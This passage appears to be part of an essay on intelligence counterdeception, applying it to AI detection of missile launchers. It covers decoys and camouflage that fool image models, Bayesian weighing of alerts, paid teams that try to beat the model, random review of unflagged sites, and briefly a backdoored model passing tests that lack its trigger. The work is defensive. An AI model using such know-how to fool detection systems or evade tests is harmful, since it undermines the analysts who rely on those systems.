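Worrying answers show that deception is plausible, not that it is happening. Most of the answers would have suggested deception by India in the spring of 1998, but they would also have suggested it in every quiet month since the American protest of 1995. The answers are more useful for estimating how many sites like this one hold dummies, which the analyst needs to know to interpret an alert.

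*Deception Recognition* (McPherson, 2010) cites Heuer's advice not to rule out deception until a systematic search has found no evidence of it. Nobody can run such a search for each of a million detections a day, so an agency would have to save it for the alerts that matter most.

### Things that do not fit

Analysts can also look for incongruities, details that do not fit the apparent story. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) summarises how R. V. Jones, the British scientist of Jones's dilemma, recommended examining an oddity: through several kinds of sensor, at different resolutions, and by comparing how much the observations vary as well as their average. If a real launcher unit has between two and ten vehicles in view on any day, with an average of six, then a site that shows exactly six in every picture has the right average but too little variation. A detection model that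 scores each picture separately would not detect this. But an analyst could use the model's stored counts to check months of pictures in minutes, even if nobody can explain any of the detections.

Jones also suggested operations that force the enemy to reveal more. An agency might fly a drone openly towards the suspected launcher, since a crew would probably drive a real one away and a dummy would stay where it was.

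A single anomaly is rarely enough to establish deception. Stech and Elsässer point out that fog and a smokescreen can look the same in one picture. But fog would not cover the same brigade for a month, while a coordinated deception should leave a consistent pattern across times, places and sensors. Looking for such patterns can also help explain a model's errors. If the model misses one launcher on a hazy day, the haze is a likely cause, but a new disguise is more likely if it misses every launcher of one brigade in clear weather and in pictures from two satellites. Stech and Elsässer warn that analysts often attribute anomalies to gaps in collection or processing errors. An opaque model makes that mistake easier, because model error is always a possible explanation and is hard to check.

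### Deception as a competing hypothesis

In the analysis of competing hypotheses, Heuer's best-known method, analysts list several explanations and compare each piece of evidence with all of them. Stech and Elsässer think the ordinary version can make people easier to deceive, because it does not require them to ask how often the same evidence would appear if an explanation were false. In their example, an agency detects krypton gas and infers that a country is enriching uranium. (Krypton actually comes from reprocessing spent fuel, but the argument is the same.) Engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so the gas is weak evidence in a country with many pipelines. A government could even release some to frighten its neighbours. Stech and Elsässer therefore add deception to the list of hypotheses and have analysts estimate how probable each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis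 were true and if it were false.

For an alert, the ratio that bears on deception is

P(alert | real launcher) / P(alert | staged scene)

In the version of the earlier 1,000-site example with decoys but no camouflage, there are 20 launchers, 40 decoys and 940 ordinary sites. The model flags a launcher with probability 0.95, a decoy with probability 0.90 and an ordinary site with probability 0.01. A launcher is only 1.06 times as likely to be flagged as a decoy (0.95/0.90), so an alert hardly helps to tell the two apart. A launcher is 95 times as likely to be flagged as an ordinary site (0.95/0.01), so an alert makes it much less likely that the site is ordinary.

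The analyst then looks for evidence with a more useful ratio. Suppose a radar image shows an echo like a launcher's, but no fuel or supply vehicle appears in ten days of images. The table uses invented probabilities for both findings. Its last column shows what an analyst would conclude from the same evidence without considering that the scene might be staged.

| Evidence | Probability if real | If staged | If ordinary | Chance of a real launcher | Same, ignoring staging |
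|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alert | | | | 2% | 2% |
| The alert | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 30% | 66% |
| Launcher-like radar echo | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 65% | 94% |
| No supply vehicle in ten days | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 38% | 84% |

US agencies have to express such estimates in the standard terms of Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in 2015 and has since amended. On its scale, a 38 percent chance is "unlikely" and an 84 percent chance is "very likely". The two analysts have seen the same evidence, but only one has asked about decoys.

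The absence of a supply vehicle is negative evidence, which people tend to overlook. In *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, McNaught (2011) found that including negative evidence improved the performance of this kind of calculation.

The result depends heavily on the estimated number of decoys. With four decoys instead of 40, the final chance of a real launcher would be 75 percent. The calculation also assumes that the items of evidence are independent under each hypothesis, so the analyst must not count the alert and its heat map as separate evidence. An opponent who learns that analysts look for supply vehicles can send one.

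### How well these methods work

Analysts have clearly detected some deceptions. In March 1990, a fire appeared to destroy Libya's chemical weapons plant at Rabta, and US intelligence reported the fire as real. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020) describes how a recent graduate of the CIA's deception course used competing hypotheses to show that the Libyans had staged it by painting burn marks on the walls, burning tyres to make smoke and sending ambulances. In the early 1980s, a US Air Force group compared ten years of satellite pictures of Chekhov and Sharapovo, two sites near Moscow that looked like research facilities. The group worked out from anomalies in the pictures that the sites concealed deep wartime bunkers for the Soviet leadership.

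Bruce spent half his career in counterdeception and wanted the agencies to rebuild it, so he had reason to pick examples that favored it. Nobody knows how many staged scenes the same methods missed, or whether another careful analyst would have noticed the paint at Rabta without them. The Soviet case took ten years of pictures of fixed buildings, so it gives little reason to expect the same success against a launcher on a road.

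The rest of the evidence is thinner. Stech and Elsässer applied their method to the Battle of Midway sixty years later, when the outcome was already known. McPherson reports that an eight-phase process for detecting deception succeeded at the strategic level, but gives no figures. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the method "proven" in its opening lines.

Looking too hard for deception also does harm. James Angleton, who ran CIA counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, believed Soviet deception was everywhere, and the agency spent years doubting the defector Yuri Nosenko. According to Bruce, the experience left senior operations officers so hostile to the idea of strategic deception that they resisted later efforts to study it.

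Agencies may also lack people who know the methods. A graduate programme in denial and deception trained more than 750 officials between 2002 and 2015, but Bruce wrote in 2020 that the discipline had since withered. McPherson found in 2010 that the "Detection of Adversary Deception" section of the US joint manual on military deception did not explain how to detect deception.

### Paying people to beat the model

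An agency can find out how often decoys fool a model by building some and testing them. It could buy netting, paint and inflatable launchers, and pay a team for every real launcher the team hides from the model and every dummy the model reports as a launcher. Denmark has tried decoys against radar satellites, though the public account gives no detection rates. Bruce describes a US precedent in which an interagency committee analysed how well various camouflage materials worked against intelligence sensors.

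The tests would replace guesses in the table above with measurements. If the model flags 90 of 100 dummies, the analyst knows that an alert barely helps tell dummies from launchers. The team should try to fool the analysts too, because a dummy that the model flags but every analyst rejects does little harm.

The team should have the same knowledge an opponent might have. One group could work with public models and commercial images, and another could have the model itself, as an enemy might after capturing a drone. The agency should then report the results for each trick separately instead of averaging them, since an opponent will use the trick that works best.

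Even a good result leaves a lot of doubt. If the model detects launchers under a new net in all 30 trials, its true miss rate could still be almost 10 percent, because a model that misses 9.5 percent of them would detect all 30 in about one in twenty sets of independent trials. If the team never beats the model, it may have been too small, or a week may have been too short to find methods that an army has years to develop. The best people for the team may also not be the agency's best analysts. McPherson writes that nobody knows of any correlation between skill at planning deception and skill at analysing it.

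### Looking where the model found nothing

Tests with an agency's own camouflage cannot show whether the enemy is using something else. To find out, people have to check places where the model raised no alert, and they should choose those places at random so that the enemy cannot predict them.

If a share *m* of the unflagged places holds a missed target, and reviewers recognise every target they look at, the chance that *n* random places include no miss is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, this must be no more than 0.05, so

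*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *m*)

For small *m*, that is about 3/*m*. However, reviewers will not recognise every disguised launcher. If they recognise only half, *m*/2 replaces *m*, and they need to check about twice as many places.

| Share of unflagged places with a missed target | Places to review | Hours at five minutes each | Places if reviewers recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 | 598 |
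| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,496 | 59,914 |

The formula assumes a very large number of sites, and reviewers can check somewhat fewer when the list is short. In the earlier example, where camouflage hid seven or eight launchers among 978 unflagged sites, reviewers would need to check between 300 and 340 sites, about a third of the list.

Missed launchers may be rarer than one in 10,000 squares over a whole coastline, so checking a random sample would take a lot of reviewers' time. If they sped up to 1.2 seconds a square, they would probably miss camouflaged launchers. The agency can save effort by sampling more heavily where launchers could plausibly be, such as near roads and hard ground, as long as every place keeps some chance of being selected.

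If reviewers check a sample of 3,000 unflagged places and find no missed targets, the agency can be 95 percent confident that no more than about one unflagged place in 1,000 holds a target they would recognise. Any miss they find gives engineers a correctly labelled picture of a disguise that works, which they would not otherwise have. Finding such disguises would justify some of the manual scanning that Pierson wants to reserve for exceptional cases.

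### Different models and secret cues

A second model helps if it fails on different things. Suppose two models each miss 7 of 10 camouflaged launchers. If their misses are independent, about 5 launchers will be missed by both, so analysts who act on an alert from either model would find about 5 instead of 3. If the models rely on the same features, the second adds nothing. The experiments on transfer suggest that two photographic models with similar training data would often share weaknesses. A photographic model and a radar model should share fewer, because paint that changes how a launcher looks in a photograph may not change its radar echo.

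But this rule also passes on any decoy that fools either model. An agency could instead treat disagreement between the models as evidence. Using the probabilities from the first table, a real launcher would trigger the photographic model but not the radar model with probability 0.95 × 0.20, or 0.19, while a decoy would do so with probability 0.90 × 0.80, or 0.72. This disagreement therefore multiplies the odds that the object is a decoy rather than a real launcher by almost four, and the analyst learns this without knowing why either model gave its answer.

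Keeping cues secret keeps all of these measures effective for longer. According to Bruce, the Soviet Union learned so much about American satellites from spies and press leaks that US officials set up specially restricted collection programmes to get round its countermeasures. By the same reasoning, an agency could keep a second model in reserve only to check the main one, and never publish its detections or use it to choose targets.

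Bruce also gives a reason not to take secrecy too far. The committee that ran the American effort in the 1980s was secretive and insular, and he thinks its successor did much better partly because it worked with collectors, trainers and researchers across the agencies. A reserve model would soon be out of date if it were so secret that its own engineers could not update it with new pictures.

### Reasons, test results or neither

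Some people think an analyst should not rely on a detection without knowing the reasons for it. Directive 203 gives them a strong argument. It requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, including possible denial and deception. They must also explain their uncertainty and assess plausible alternatives. An analyst who knows only that a model returned a score of 0.93 can hardly do that. Speed makes the problem worse. Edmondson, a US naval intelligence analyst, argues in the essay *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility can make deeper understanding harder to sustain. Knowing the reasons for a detection also helps after a failure, when someone has to work out which other reports to distrust.

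The best reply is that the explanations available for a model's answer often have little to do with whether a launcher is real. A heat map cannot expose a perfect dummy, and explanations mostly made people more willing to accept an answer they could see. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because the assessments sound authoritative. The directive does not settle the question, since it never mentions AI and its amendments deal with matters such as annual training and an independent ombudsman. It calls for an account of the method, and "this model flags nine in ten of our own dummies" is more informative than a heat map.

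Pierson observes that agencies often hold AI to a higher standard than human analysts, expecting it to be "simultaneously accurate, explainable, and robust to adversarial manipulation". She regards this as risk management by people who are accountable for the result, rather than as prejudice. But human reasoning is often hidden too. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that finished reports usually omit the alternatives an analyst considered and the source biases he or she weighed.

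There is still a good case for testing models more strictly than analysts. An analyst's colleagues may not share his or her blind spot, but a model repeats the same error at every site, so an opponent who finds the error can exploit it everywhere at once. Rather than assume that analysts would pass the stricter tests, an agency could find out by showing them the same dummies.

Others argue that a model's resistance to deception in tests matters more than whether it can give reasons. Decision-makers already depend on senses other than their own, and Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence itself in *AI and Expertise* as a delegation of sensing and sense-making. A general can rely on a radar receiver without understanding it, provided that somebody has tested it in the conditions where it will be used. Pierson's goal of "justified confidence" in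 a system's performance is close to this view. Reasons can also give false comfort, since anyone at Rabta could have cited the smoke and the burned walls as reasons to believe in the fire.

However, an enemy can use tricks that were not in the test, and a test record becomes less useful as the enemy learns. A model with a backdoor can pass every test that does not include the backdoor's trigger. Tests also cannot show how many decoys the enemy will put out, and in the worked example, changing that number moved the answer from 75 to 38 percent.

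A more pessimistic view is that neither reasons nor tests suffice against a capable opponent. Good decoys limit what an alert can prove. Bruce cites a study of 161 deceptions between 1914 and 1972 in which the deceivers succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. In his own study of eight major intelligence failures, denial contributed to all eight and deception to six. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, add that a deception that fails to convince can still leave its target unsure what to believe, which may be nearly as useful to the deceiver.

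These figures probably overstate the problem. The 161 cases cover almost the same period as Whaley's count and probably omit many failed deceptions in the same way. A study of intelligence failures also leaves out the deceptions that analysts saw through. Daniel and colleagues point out that a deception succeeds only if the target acts on the false belief in a way that benefits the deceiver. If there is time, an agency that cannot tell whether a launcher is real can still wait for a second picture before anyone fires at it.

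Partial defences can also make deception more expensive. An opponent who knows that the agency compares photographs with radar needs decoys that fool both, and may be able to afford only ten instead of forty. Even if all ten were perfect, 20 of the 30 objects that look like launchers would be real, compared with 20 of 60 before.
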